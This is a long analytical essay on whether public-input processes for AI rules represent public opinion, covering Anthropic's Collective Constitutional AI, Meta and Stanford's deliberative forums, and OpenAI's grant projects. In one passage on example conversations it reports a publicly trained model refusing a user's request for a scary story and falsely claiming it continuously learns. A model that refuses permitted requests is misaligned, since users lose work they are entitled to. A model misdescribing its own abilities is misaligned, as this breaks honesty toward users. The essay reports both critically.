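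Connor's evidence comes from the developers' public remarks, press coverage and this Dutch case. The argument goes too far if it means that the agreement is unreal, because when nine in ten voters say that a chatbot should be honest, they do agree about that. But the Dutch complaint does apply to a constitution, whose principles have to work together in the same model. The participants approved the principles one at a time, and nobody asked them what the chatbot should do when two of them conflict.

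### Why popular statements failed

The team ranked the 275 statements by group-aware consensus, the product of the agreement rates in the opinion groups. Small and colleagues estimate the rate for a group *g* and a statement *s* as

$$P(\text{agree} \mid g, s) = \frac{1 + A}{2 + N}$$

where *A* is the number of people in the group who agreed and *N* is the number who voted, including those who chose "pass". The added 1 and 2 keep a statement with very few votes close to one half, so that three early supporters cannot send it to the top.

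Polis can divide participants into two to five groups, and here it found two. A statement's score is the share of support in one group multiplied by the share in the other, and the lowest score included in the constitution was 0.723. Suppose one group contains 80% of participants, and 90% of that group and 40% of the other support a statement. Its overall support is 80%, but it scores 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36, and is left out. A statement with 86% support in each group has only six points more support overall, but it scores 0.86 × 0.86, or about 0.74, and is included.

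A simple majority could not put a statement into the constitution, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants choose would govern. To reach 0.723, a statement needed the support of at least 72% of each group, even if the other group was unanimous, and about 85% of each if the groups agreed equally.

The published votes show how the filter affected some real statements. The rates for the two groups include the formula's small adjustment.

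| Statement about the AI | Voters who agreed | Larger group | Smaller group | Score | Above 0.723? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It should always give balanced information reflecting both sides of the political spectrum | 86% | 85% | 86% | 0.73 | Yes |
| It should respect non-Western perspectives | 84% | 85% | 81% | 0.69 | No |
| It should not act as if giving official professional advice | 81% | 79% | 84% | 0.66 | No |
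| It should take care to balance both sides on controversial political issues | 80% | 81% | 80% | 0.64 | No |
| It should protect free speech and not censor, even if content is offensive | 73% | 75% | 70% | 0.53 | No |
| It should act in support of democracy | 66% | 67% | 65% | 0.44 | No |
| It should put the common good above individual preferences or rights | 59% | 57% | 62% | 0.35 | No |

The two groups did not differ much in any of these cases. The score is meant to stop a large group from overruling a small one, but here it mainly required very high agreement from everybody. Huang and colleagues give the statement about the common good as an example of one that failed for "lack of consensus across the opinion groups", along with its opposite, which puts individual liberty above collective welfare. But a majority of voters in each group agreed with each statement, and the disagreement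 was within the groups.

Two of the statements in the table say almost the same thing about political balance, yet one passed and the other failed. The statement about non-Western perspectives missed the cut-off by 0.03, although only 17 of its 214 voters disagreed with it. Another 18 chose "pass", which lowers the score as much as a "disagree" does. With so few voters, chance could have moved its score by almost 0.1 in either direction. The selection is therefore reliable for statements near the top of the ranking but rather arbitrary around the cut-off. The median score of all 275 statements was 0.70, which is close to the cut-off.

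Huang and colleagues chose the 0.723 threshold to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution, not to mark a level of public agreement. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution, then split the participants' statements into separate ideas and worked down the ranking until they had 95 of those too. They had not changed their training software, and thought it more likely to work on a text of about the same length and density as the one it had handled before. Equal length also made the two models easier to compare, and they noted that there was no "true" reference point for a threshold.

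These are good reasons for an experiment. They also mean that the length of Anthropic's constitution determined how much agreement the public's principles needed to be included. If Anthropic had written a longer text, respect for non-Western perspectives might well have been included. The paper mentions an alternative that would have avoided this: keeping every statement and giving the more widely supported ones more weight in training.

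The constitution fails the test for representation of perspectives because the filter is designed to remove contested views, whichever side they are on. It includes neither the view that a chatbot should be uncensored nor the view that it should correct historical injustices. This has some value, because it protects people on each side from the other's rule, but it leaves out the questions on which a company most needs to know how the public divides.

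### From 95 ideas to 75 principles

The researchers then merged overlapping ideas among the 95. Three people did this independently and then resolved their disagreements. For example, they combined statements against racist remarks, encouragement of racism, and discrimination into a single principle, and reduced six statements about harm to three.

Merging similar statements removes emphasis. When many people submit versions of the same idea, it may matter to them, or they may not have seen each other's statements. Huang and colleagues admit that keeping the duplicates would in some sense "have better preserved majority opinions", and are not sure that they made the right choice. Anthropic did not merge duplicates in its own constitution, which uses the word "harmless" six times. The public constitution has several principles devoted to truthfulness, but each counts for no more than the principle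 of choosing the response with "the least jealousy towards humans". The participants had no way to say which rules mattered most to them.

The last step was to turn each statement into an instruction for comparing two answers. Most of the changes look minor. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." But the format can weaken a rule, because one answer is always selected, even when neither follows the rule. Participants agreed that the AI should always identify itself as an AI immediately. The corresponding principle selects whichever answer "most identifies" itself as coming from an AI, even if it doesn't do so clearly. The team considered a template that quoted each statement word for word, but preferred to stay close to a style it knew would work.

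Comparing the statements with the principles gives little reason to suspect that the editors added their own opinions. The published merging decisions are easy to follow, and outsiders can check them. However, Huang and colleagues do not describe asking participants whether the 75 principles reflected their views, so the only evidence for this part of the claim is the editors' records.

### What the two constitutions have in common

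The researchers labelled every principle in both constitutions with a word or two, such as "objectivity", compared the labels, and found an overlap of roughly 50%. The public constitution puts more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and over half of its principles encourage good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. Anthropic's constitution has principles with no close match in the public one, including one against giving an impression of medical authority and one in favour of answers suitable for children.

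The votes suggest that the public cared about how the AI handles medical advice, even though the final principles do not mention it. Of the people who voted on whether the AI should avoid acting as if it gives official professional advice, such as medical or legal advice, 81% agreed, but the statement fell below the cut-off. Fewer supported a ban, with 63% agreeing that the AI should not give medical advice at all and 44% saying the same of economic or financial advice. Participants seem to have distinguished between giving advice and posing as a professional. That distinction would have been useful for Anthropic to know, but it does not appear in the 75 principles.

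Huang and colleagues also measured how divided opinion was on each statement. Their index is 1 minus the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed, so an even split scores 1 and a unanimous vote scores 0. The median was 0.25, roughly the score of a statement with which 80% agreed and 5% disagreed. They conclude that public participation in AI development could "transcend partisan divides".

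Votes on rules this general don't show that people agree on how a chatbot should apply them. Hardly anyone will vote for a dishonest chatbot, but people who agree that it should be honest may still disagree about what it should say on abortion or immigration. "Collective Constitutional AI" lists this problem among its limitations and suggests showing participants examples of what a model would do under each rule, or asking them to judge particular cases.

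### How the trained models behaved

The public model was trained on the public constitution and the standard model on Anthropic's. Their training was otherwise identical, down to the random seeds. They performed about equally well in general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human ratings showed no significant difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, the standard model led by 22 Elo points, which means that it would win about 53% of direct comparisons. The 2023 post reports no significant difference in harmlessness, while the 2024 paper calls the difference "only just statistically significant".

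The clearest result was on social bias, which the researchers measured with a test called BBQ. The test gives a model questions without enough information to answer them and records whether it relies on a stereotype. A question might mention an old man and a young man and then ask which was bad with computers. The public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions in the test, with an especially large reduction on disability, which fits the constitution's emphasis on accessibility. In the post, Huang and colleagues describe the difference as clear but small.

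Low bias is desirable in a chatbot, but it is not evidence that the model represents the public. Real populations hold many stereotypes, so a model that copied them faithfully would do worse on the BBQ bias benchmark.

A second test, OpinionQA, seems more directly relevant to representation because it compares a model's answers with those Americans gave to the same questions in opinion surveys. The answers of the public model, which was trained on the public's principles, were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, than the standard model's were.

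Huang and colleagues attribute the lower score to refusals. The public constitution contains several requests for impartiality, and the model trained on it more often declined to give an opinion, which survey respondents seldom do. If this explanation is right, the lower score is not a sign of failure, because OpinionQA measures whether a model shares people's opinions, while the consultation collected their preferences for how it should behave. People can hold strong political views and still want a chatbot that stays out of politics.

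The study did not test whether the model followed its constitution, as its authors acknowledge. Instead, they give example conversations, using prompts that two of them designed to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model declined to take a view. When asked whether dogfights to the death should be banned, the public model said yes, while the standard model changed the subject. The public model's answers fit a constitution that values facts and actively preventing harm, but examples chosen to show a contrast cannot establish how often it occurs.

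Another principle is to prefer the response that is "least scary". When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused and the standard model wrote one. Probably few of the people who voted against a scary AI meant to ban horror stories for those who want them. One participant had proposed a rule with an exception, that the AI should not scare younger users "unless they ask". About 71% of those who voted on it agreed, which was too few for the rule to be included.

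In another conversation, a user asked whether the model could learn new things. The standard model said that its knowledge came from training and did not change with new experiences. The public model said that it was designed to "continuously learn and improve". The researchers connect this misleading answer to a principle that the model should prefer responses indicating "learning from mistakes and improvement". The constitution also includes a principle that the model should be as truthful as possible. Participants had approved both principles, and the team had left the choice between them to the model. Huang and colleagues say that such trade-offs need "much more human input and care".

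Even if the principles had summarized public opinion perfectly, their effect on the model would also have depended on engineers' training decisions, which nobody had voted on. Both models were trained on the same prompts, which the team now thinks was "likely a mistake" because some of the public principles may have had no relevant prompts. Early versions of both models overemphasized harmlessness so much that they answered "hey" with an apology for their previous responses, and the researchers fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight.

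### The claim that survives

The flaws in the sample matter less for some conclusions than for others. Most American adults would probably have accepted most of the 75 principles in 2023, even though most adults could not have taken part. If only a quarter of adults would have passed the screening, and 90% of that quarter support a principle, it would lack a national majority only if fewer than 37% of other adults supported it. That is hard to imagine for a rule such as "be honest" or "do not encourage self-harm".

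The same reasoning does not support more precise claims. The difference between a score of 0.69 and one of 0.73 is sensitive to who was in the sample, and so is any estimate of how the country divides over free speech or historical injustice. The constitution does not address such divisive questions because the filter removed them. It also cannot show what Americans would want after hearing the arguments.

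Huang and colleagues acknowledge much of this in their ethics statement. They want to avoid overly strong claims that the input represents "the will of the U.S. public as a whole", and they decline to break down the votes by demographic group partly because they did not want to suggest that participants "spoke for" anyone. Elsewhere in the paper they write of a "representative sample of the American public" and the values of "everyday Americans", but a screened sample can't support those descriptions. The ethics statement is more accurate. About a thousand Americans who already followed AI voted on proposed rules one at a time, without discussion, and the 75 principles are the rules that a large majority accepted.

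## Whether Meta's Community Forums represented informed national opinion

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI voted on rules without hearing the arguments about them. Meta's forums used Deliberative Polling, which includes a briefing and discussion, so Meta and Stanford could make stronger claims about the results. Chang and colleagues call the 1,545 people in the October 2023 forum "highly representative" of the populations of Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and conclude that the findings apply to each population.

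The reasoning is James Fishkin's. He directs the Stanford lab that designed the event and is one of the report's authors. His argument for any Deliberative Poll runs roughly as follows:

1. Before the event, the sample resembles the country's adults in its characteristics and opinions.
2. The event gives participants balanced information and a discussion with people who disagree.
3. The event causes any changes in their opinions.
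4. Therefore, their final opinions show what the country's adults would think under the same conditions.

Likewise, if a drug lowers blood pressure in a sample of trial patients, doctors expect it to do the same for similar patients who have never taken it. The inference fails if the trial patients differ from other patients in a way that affects their response.

### From 16,344 people to 1,545

YouGov recruited the participants from its opt-in panels. It interviewed about 4,000 panel members in each country and asked them all whether they would be interested in a series of online discussions. About a third said yes, and YouGov assigned most of them to the forum and the rest to a control group.

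| Stage | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Interested | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited to the forum | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Took part, as a share of those interviewed | 8.4% | 9.4% | 10.4% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Assigned to the control group | 472 | 291 | 350 | 389 | 1,502 |
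| Completed both control surveys | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |

People therefore selected themselves when they joined a survey panel, again when they said they were interested, and again when they turned up. About 35% of a random sample of voters came to the Manchester event in 1994, compared with fewer than 10% of those interviewed here, all of whom had already volunteered for surveys. Stanford's lab has used a stronger recruitment method elsewhere. Participedia's *America in One Room* (2022) lists the method for that national event, which had 523 participants, as a stratified random sample, meaning that the organisers divided the population into groups and drew people at random from each.

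Turnout was nearly double the target of 200 people per country. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for differences between people who accept an invitation and people who decline it. Meta tries to reduce those differences by providing technology, an internet connection and childcare to participants who need them. This support helps people who want to take part but otherwise couldn't, but it doesn't bring in people who don't want to spend a weekend discussing chatbots.

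To count as interested, people also had to agree to share their email addresses with Stanford. Several of the forum's proposals were about what chatbots may do with personal data, and the people most protective of their own data were probably less likely to agree to this condition. If so, the sample understates the public's concern about privacy, and the public's support for user control is, if anything, even stronger than the strong support among participants.

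### What weighting can and cannot repair

Chang and colleagues write that the results "are weighted results, and therefore, the results are generalizable". Weighting alone does not guarantee this. It can correct the balance of the traits it uses if the sample contains enough people in each group.

Only 26 of the 336 participants in Brazil, or 7.7%, had no more than a primary education. Weighting raised their share of the sample to 21.7%, so each of them counts almost three times. This is better than leaving them at 7.7%, but 26 people is a very small group from which to estimate the opinions of a fifth of the country. Even if they had been a random sample of Brazilians with little schooling, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question would be about 19 percentage points either way.

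The weighting also varied by country. For the United States, YouGov used the 2019 American Community Survey, a large census survey, and adjusted for race as well as age, gender and education. For Germany, the report has no data on education after secondary school. In Brazil, even after weighting, 42% of participants had stopped at secondary school, compared with 54% of the control group.

No weight in the report corrects for willingness to take part. Let *r* be the share of panel members who said they were interested, *I* the level of support for a proposal among them, and *U* the level among everyone else. If all the interested people took part, the sample would be wrong by

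$$\text{error} = (1 - r)(I - U)$$

With *r* at 33.5%, suppose that 60% of interested people and 45% of the others favour a proposal. Support in the sample would be 60% when the true figure for the panel is 50%, an error of about 10 percentage points (0.665 × 15). If the same 15-point gap exists among young and old, men and women, and graduates and non-graduates, weighting by age, gender and education will not change the error.

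The forum's American participants probably included far too many chatbot users to be representative. Before the event, 59.5% of them had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Pew Research Center had found in March 2023 that 14% of American adults had used ChatGPT. The two questions differ slightly, and many people tried chatbots in the seven months between the survey and the forum, but the national share is unlikely to have quadrupled in that time.

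The share of chatbot users in the sample matters because users and non-users disagreed. In the United States, users were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely to think that people should be free to use chatbots however they like, including for romance. If a quarter of American adults had used a chatbot by October, a 25-point gap would mean that the sample overstated national support by (0.595 − 0.25) × 25, or about 9 points. Chang and colleagues answer that users and non-users held broadly similar views and usually moved towards each other during the event. That is a fair reply for Brazil and Germany, where the differences were mostly small, but the American gaps were among the largest of the four countries and narrowed only slightly.

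### A control group of interested people

Chang and colleagues also compare the opinions of participants and controls before the event, which is a more demanding test than comparing demographics. They call this "a check on attitudinal representativeness". In three countries the two groups gave very similar answers. Their average ratings differed significantly on three of 36 proposals in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States.

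But the controls had also said that they were interested. If interested people have unusual opinions about AI, both groups will have them, and the comparison will show no difference. It can detect only a difference that arose afterwards, between invited people who gave up a weekend and controls who just had to fill in a second questionnaire. About 39% of the people invited took part, compared with 74% of the controls.

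A better comparison was probably possible. YouGov interviewed 10,868 people who did not say they were interested, and the report describes these interviews as part of a baseline survey. If that survey included the questions about the proposals, Stanford could compare participants with people who had not expressed interest, as the Manchester researchers did. Chang and colleagues report no such comparison.

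The German sample failed even the easier check, as participants differed significantly from the controls on 13 of the 36 proposals. At the 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about two such differences (36 × 0.05 = 1.8). The Germans who took part seem to have been more cautious about chatbots and more trusting of international experts than other Germans who had expressed an interest. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), participants gave 7.71 to relying on globally recognised sources such as the World Health Organization, and the controls gave 7.14. Participants were less supportive than the controls of relying on national sources (5.32 against 6.02) and of letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots (3.77 against 4.83).

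Chang and colleagues reply that these differences were small and that the two groups were on the same side of each question. This is mostly right, and a company that only wanted to know whether Germans favour a proposal would rarely get different answers from the two groups. But the differences are as large as the effects the report attributes to deliberation. On using people's online activity to personalise answers, German participants and controls differed by 0.94 points before deliberation began, and only one of the significant effects of deliberation in Germany was larger.

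### What the discussion changed

To measure the effect of the event, Chang and colleagues subtract the change in the control group from the change among participants:

$$\text{effect} = (P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Here *P* is the participants' average rating and *C* is the controls'. The value of subtracting the controls' change is clearest for a proposal that chatbots should use past conversations to improve the service even if the user is not informed. American participants' support fell by 0.97 points. The controls' support also fell, by 0.37, perhaps because of something in the news or because the first questionnaire had made them think. The effect of the event was therefore about −0.60. In Germany, participants' support fell by 0.91 points, but the controls' support fell by about half as much, and the remaining effect was not statistically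 significant.

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between participants and controls before the event, out of 36 | 3 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Significant effects of the event, out of 36 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 4 |
| Number expected by chance | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Largest effect, in points | −1.15 | +1.01 | +0.99 | −0.60 |
| Proposal with the largest effect | Use past conversations without informing the user | Rely mainly on the user's national organisations for information | Use past conversations if users know and can delete them | Use past conversations without informing the user |

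Spain's eleven effects and Brazil's seven are well above what chance would produce. The four in the United States are less convincing. Four or more false positives would turn up about 10% of the time if the 36 tests were independent, and a cluster of them is more likely here because the same people answered related questions.

Five of Germany's eight effects were on proposals where participants and controls had differed at the start. In all five, the event appeared to bring the groups closer together, though some of this would probably have happened anyway. When two groups differ partly by chance, the difference tends to shrink when researchers measure it again (regression to the mean). On whether people may use a chatbot to help with a relationship without telling the other person, German participants hardly moved, from 3.16 to 3.04, while the controls dropped from 3.88 to 3.31. Subtracting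 one change from the other produced a significant effect of deliberation. The participants' own ratings account for only about half of Germany's largest effect, on national sources, and the rest comes from a fall in the controls' ratings.

The best evidence that discussion mattered is that the results agreed across countries. In all four, participants turned against the use of past conversations without the user's knowledge more than the controls did, and the effect was significant everywhere except Germany. Participants in all four also became more favourable to using past conversations if users know about it and can see and delete their history, and this effect was significant in three. YouGov recruited each sample separately, so each country is a partial replication of the others. Coincidence is unlikely to explain why all four moved in the same direction on each of two closely related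 proposals.

Discussion had no detectable effect on participants' opinions of most proposals. Chang and colleagues argue that an opinion people still hold after a weekend of counterarguments is also a considered judgment. This is true if the participants encountered and understood the counterarguments.

### How well informed the participants were

Participants answered five factual questions before and after the forum. In Germany, Spain and the United States, the share of correct answers rose on every question, and in Brazil it rose on four. The biggest gain was on what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or give false information as if it were true. The share of German participants who knew this rose from 39.5% to 60.0%.

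The final scores were still low, although the briefing materials contained all the answers. Across five questions in four countries, a majority answered correctly in only four of 20 cases. After the event, 37% of American participants could pick out an accurate definition of how chatbots work, and 24% knew what kind of data developers use to train language models. In Brazil, the share who could pick out the chatbot definition fell slightly.

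How much this matters depends on the proposal. A person does not need to know about training data to decide whether a chatbot should disclose that it is one. The second premise mainly requires participants to know the arguments for and against each proposal. Chang and colleagues' questions tested facts about the technology instead, so they do not show whether supporters of humanlike chatbots learned the arguments against such chatbots.

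Who wrote the briefing also matters. An advisory committee vetted it and supplied many of the experts, but Meta says it develops the materials with Stanford and outside specialists. This arrangement is a weaker safeguard than Fishkin's practice in Australia, where both referendum campaigns had to accept the text. Opposing sides are hard to identify on a question about chatbot design, though privacy groups and the makers of companion chatbots would be reasonable candidates.

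Participants talked in groups of 8 to 10. A view that 5% of people hold would be absent from about 60% of randomly formed groups of ten, so most groups would have heard it only if the briefing or the experts raised it.

Some of the final answers are hard to reconcile. After the event, 78.2% of Brazilian participants agreed that developers should train chatbots to offer friendly companionship only, with no romance. But 63.7% agreed that users should be able to interact with chatbots "in any way they desire within legal bounds", so at least 42% must have supported both proposals. When a third proposal explicitly included romantic relationships among the things users could do, only 37.7% were in favour. The other three countries show the same overlap to a smaller degree. Participants rated each proposal separately, so they never had to choose between them. A company could therefore cite majority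 support in the Brazilian results for either permitting or banning romantic chatbots.

### Four national samples

The forum's answers varied a great deal by country. Before discussion, Brazilian participants gave an average rating of 7.01 to chatbots using additional data, such as people's online activity, to personalise their answers. German participants gave it 4.04. Discussion barely changed these averages, which were 6.73 and 3.92 afterwards, with 65% of Brazilian participants and 32% of German participants in favour.

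Part of the gap between Brazil and Germany may come from which Germans attended, since the German controls were at 4.98. But the Brazilian controls were at 7.09, so the two countries were more than two points apart even among people who did not attend. The final ratings of all four countries average 5.4, which is mildly favourable and describes neither Brazil nor Germany. Replacing Spain with India or Nigeria would change the average. It could represent world opinion only if the four countries were a sample of the world's countries, but Meta picked them.

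Chang and colleagues avoid this mistake by keeping the countries separate, but the publicity was less precise. *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, a news item from Stanford CDDRL, the centre that houses the lab, includes a link that describes the 2023 event as revealing "the global public's nuanced views".

Participants in all four countries agreed on some points. Majorities in each supported letting the chatbot use online activity only with the user's permission, from 58% in Germany to 83% in Brazil. Majorities in each also opposed making chatbots as humanlike as possible without the user's knowledge, but accepted humanlike chatbots if the user is informed. No single way of telling users that they are talking to a bot had majority support in any country. The most popular option in every country was to tell them once, when they register,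 and almost nobody thought it unnecessary to tell them. A company could reasonably treat these points as common to the four national groups of participants, but they are not evidence of opinion in other countries.

### The later forums

In October 2024, Meta and Stanford held a forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The 887 participants came from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and the control groups had 1,033 people. Chang and colleagues again treat each country's deliberation as independent.

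Participants considered 19 proposals. They wanted agents to remember their past behaviour and preferences, but only if users opt in. They preferred agents adapted to their culture or region over standardised ones, and liked agents that respond to emotional cues, provided users know this is happening. They were less comfortable with agents that complete tasks without telling the user what they are doing.

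Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a short summary of the results, describes the participants as representative samples of the general population. Its methods section reports only that the sample was representative "with respect to gender" and that participants and controls were balanced in their demographics and attitudes to AI. Large majorities had used AI before, including nearly 70% in Turkey, where the figure rose to 84% after the event. Participants deliberated in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, which excluded Nigerians who do not speak English well enough for a discussion and Indians who speak only Tamil or Bengali. In those two countries, the forum therefore represented at best the adults who speak one of its languages.

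Attrition may have been high in India. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* describes what seems to be the Indian part of this forum. A baseline survey reached 1,068 people, 570 entered the treatment and control groups, and 271 completed the final survey.

The industry-wide forum of November 2025 had 503 participants from India and the United States. Meta was now joined by Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. According to Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI*, academics and non-profit organisations, including CIP and the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. These reviewers have less reason than Meta to favour Meta's products, so it is easier than in 2023 to accept that the materials were balanced.

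Participants supported agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks, and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to these uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people in both countries preferred agents to ask about their cultural norms rather than guess them from their location or language. They also consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

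That month Meta and Stanford held another forum in the same two countries, on AI glasses and other wearable devices. Meta reports 550 participants. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's report on the American part (2026) covers 319 people. Among them, support for glasses that capture something only when the wearer tells them to rose from 72.5% to 85.5%. American participants thought that people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public. Participants in India slightly preferred government rules, according to Stanford FSI's *Information Technology*.

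Before the event, the American participants differed from the control group on only two proposals, the number expected by chance. They learned some definitions, but only 13.4% could say afterwards what kind of data language models use. Over 90% agreed that the discussion software had given everyone an opportunity to take part, and a fifth agreed that it had sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

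The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also compares general attitudes across the forums. Before the 2023 forum, 49.8% of American participants thought AI had a positive impact on their lives. Before the November 2025 forum, 38.2% of a new sample did. Opinions formed through deliberation can also go out of date, so Meta could not assume that Americans who had deliberated about the chatbots of 2023 would give the same answers about those of 2025.

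In all ten national samples in this comparison, participants were more positive about AI after the event than before, by more than 11 points in Nigeria and Turkey. People who learn about AI and try it may tend to like it more, as the rise in chatbot use suggests, or the briefing materials or experts may have favoured AI. The comparison has no figures for the control groups, so it can't rule out a general rise in enthusiasm either, although the lower American starting point in 2025 makes that less likely for the United States. When a company that sells AI pays for the event, a shift in the same direction in every sample deserves investigation, starting with the groups' transcripts and the briefing texts.

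### Users and the general public

Meta and Stanford do not quite agree about whom the forums represent. Meta says the forums allow it to learn "directly from the people who use our platforms and technologies". YouGov recruited samples of the adult population, whether or not they had a Meta account. Chang and colleagues mention Meta's users only to explain that the four countries were chosen because each has many of them.

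Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* states in one paragraph that the forum "solicited feedback from Meta's users" and that its results suggest "the public in these regions" supports personalised AI. These two groups overlap but are not the same. People who have avoided Facebook because of its privacy record are part of the public but are not Meta's users, and they might well answer questions about personal data differently.

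A general sample is the right choice for a claim about the public, but a claim about users needs a sample of users, or at least separate results for the users within a general sample. Chang and colleagues separate people who had used chatbots from people who had not, but they do not separate users of Meta's products from non-users.

### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to asking citizens to defer to a mini-public. Even if all these problems were solved, and a perfect sample deliberated for a weekend under perfect conditions, she would still deny that its conclusions represent the people.

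Fishkin describes a Deliberative Poll as both a mirror and a filter. The sample resembles the public, and the discussion filters out opinions that rest on ignorance or haste. Lafont argues that a poll can't be both at the same time. If the filter works, the participants change their minds and the public does not, so they become a small group of unusually well-informed people who no longer mirror the public. Having agreed with the public before the discussion doesn't give them the right to speak for it afterward.

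Before the American forum, 43.7% of participants favoured letting chatbots use past conversations without informing the user, and 35.7% opposed it. Afterwards, 34.0% favoured it and 51.8% opposed it. If the sample was representative when the forum began, more Americans supported the practice than opposed it. A company that abandoned it because "the public" objected would be mistaking participants' views after the forum for public opinion.

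Lafont worries about more than the wording of such a claim. Because the discussion changed some people's minds and not others', someone who supports the practice and did not attend cannot know whether it would have changed hers. If officials follow the mini-public, they ask her to accept a decision for reasons she has not heard and might reject. Lafont thinks such blind deference is incompatible with self-government, in which citizens have to be able to persuade one another. She accepts that a mini-public can be useful if its conclusions start a wider debate.

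Fishkin agrees that the participants no longer resemble the public in their opinions, and there would be no reason to hold the event if they did. His claim is about what the public would think under good conditions, and the sample supports it in the way that a trial supports a prediction about how untreated patients would respond to treatment. He gives the result recommending rather than binding force, meaning that decision-makers and other citizens have a reason to take a view seriously because people like them came to hold it after thinking it over. His complaint that many answers in ordinary polls are barely opinions also applies here. Before the forum, nearly a quarter of the American participants had no opinion on whether an entertaining chatbot should stick to its role, so they had little existing opinion on that question to represent.

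The reply holds for a limited claim, the prediction that Americans would oppose something if they discussed it. That prediction can be right even though most Americans have not discussed it. Lafont is correct that it gives nobody authority over people who were not there, but asking those people to defer is a smaller demand when the decision is a default setting that users can change than when it is a law.

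But the prediction depends entirely on the first premise, because nobody can observe the informed public. Election results eventually show whether an ordinary poll's sample was unrepresentative. A Deliberative Poll can't be tested this way unless a whole country deliberates, so it needs a better sample than an ordinary poll does. Meta's participants, however, were volunteers who had agreed to give up a weekend. Agreement between four separate samples makes up for some of this weakness on the two proposals about past conversations. But the sample is too uncertain to show which side an informed majority would take when the estimate is as close as the 52.7% of Americans who would let a comic chatbot be offensive.

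## What OpenAI's ten grant projects represented

Meta's forums put one list of proposals to samples of people from named countries, whereas OpenAI's grant projects had no common question or population. OpenAI wanted "a broadly representative group of people" to deliberate and decide, but a footnote made choosing whom the group should represent part of the challenge. It suggested that a question about a minority might need extra members of that minority, that one about children might need teachers and psychologists, and that others might suit the people of a single region. Each suggestion implies a different constituency, and neither a panel with extra members of a minority nor a panel of psychologists would resemble the general public.

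A committee of OpenAI staff and outside experts on democratic governance chose ten teams for the variety of their backgrounds and approaches. That variety suited a programme of non-binding experiments with methods. But the grants produced ten sets of results, from different people who had worked on different questions, so nobody can quote them as the view of a single public.

According to OpenAI's published transcript of a September 2023 demo day, a presenter from the Democratic Fine-Tuning team sorted the grantees into those working on cases, on participation and on ways of combining answers. The presenter's own team worked on combining answers and was happy to let others choose whom to represent.

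The projects that OpenAI (2023) lists in its code repository differ accordingly. Three of the teams used Prolific, a company that pays people who sign up to take part in online studies, so they sampled from an opt-in panel.

| Project | Participants | Recruitment or setting | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned (Energize AI) | Large online groups | Live online platform | Guidelines with support across divided groups |
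| Case Law for AI Policy | Domain experts, then lay participants | Expert workshops; lay recruitment aimed at a mix of politics, religion, class and ethnicity | Collection of cases with judgments on how an assistant should respond |
| Collective Dialogues | 1,500 to 1,600 Americans for each of three policies | Prolific, balanced to match the census | Policies on medical advice, vaccines and wars |
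| Deliberation at Scale | Small groups on video calls | Web app that matched people who signed in | Discussion tool with an AI moderator |
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | 500 Americans | Prolific, balanced on age, sex and politics | "Moral graph" of 85 values |
| Generative Social Choice | 100 Americans, then another 100 | Prolific, balanced on age, gender and race | Five statements on personalisation |
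| Inclusive.AI | Underserved groups, including teenagers and older adults | Targeted groups; the team's own platform | Comparison of voting methods |
| Rappler | Filipinos from various sectors | Over a dozen consultations, online and in person | At least 95 policy ideas |
| Recursive Public | An international group and a Taiwanese group | Polis, plus meetings in person | Priorities for AI policy, and guidelines on one of them |
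| Ubuntu-AI | African artists and designers | Payment for contributions | Platform for training models on African creative work |

Some of these teams had aims other than measuring public opinion. Ubuntu-AI built a way for African artists to earn money by teaching models about their designs, which serves the artists' interests. The Case Law team designed a process in which people judge how an assistant should handle particular cases, and left each community to decide how those judgments become precedents. Three other teams claimed that their output reflected what Americans think or value, and they described their methods in enough detail to test the claim.

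### Policies that each party would accept

The Collective Dialogues team wanted to write policies that reflect "informed public will". *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes three runs of the team's process, on medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each run took about two weeks and cost around $10,000.

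In each run, 250 to 300 people on Remesh, a text-based discussion platform, first read about the issue, answered open questions and voted on some of one another's answers. Software estimated how they would have voted on the rest. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, turned the answers with the broadest support into draft clauses. The organisers chose which clauses to keep, and experts from their own networks revised the text. Another 250 to 300 people then commented on the draft and gave reasons for and against it. Finally, 1,000 people read the policy and a selection of those reasons, then voted on the policy.

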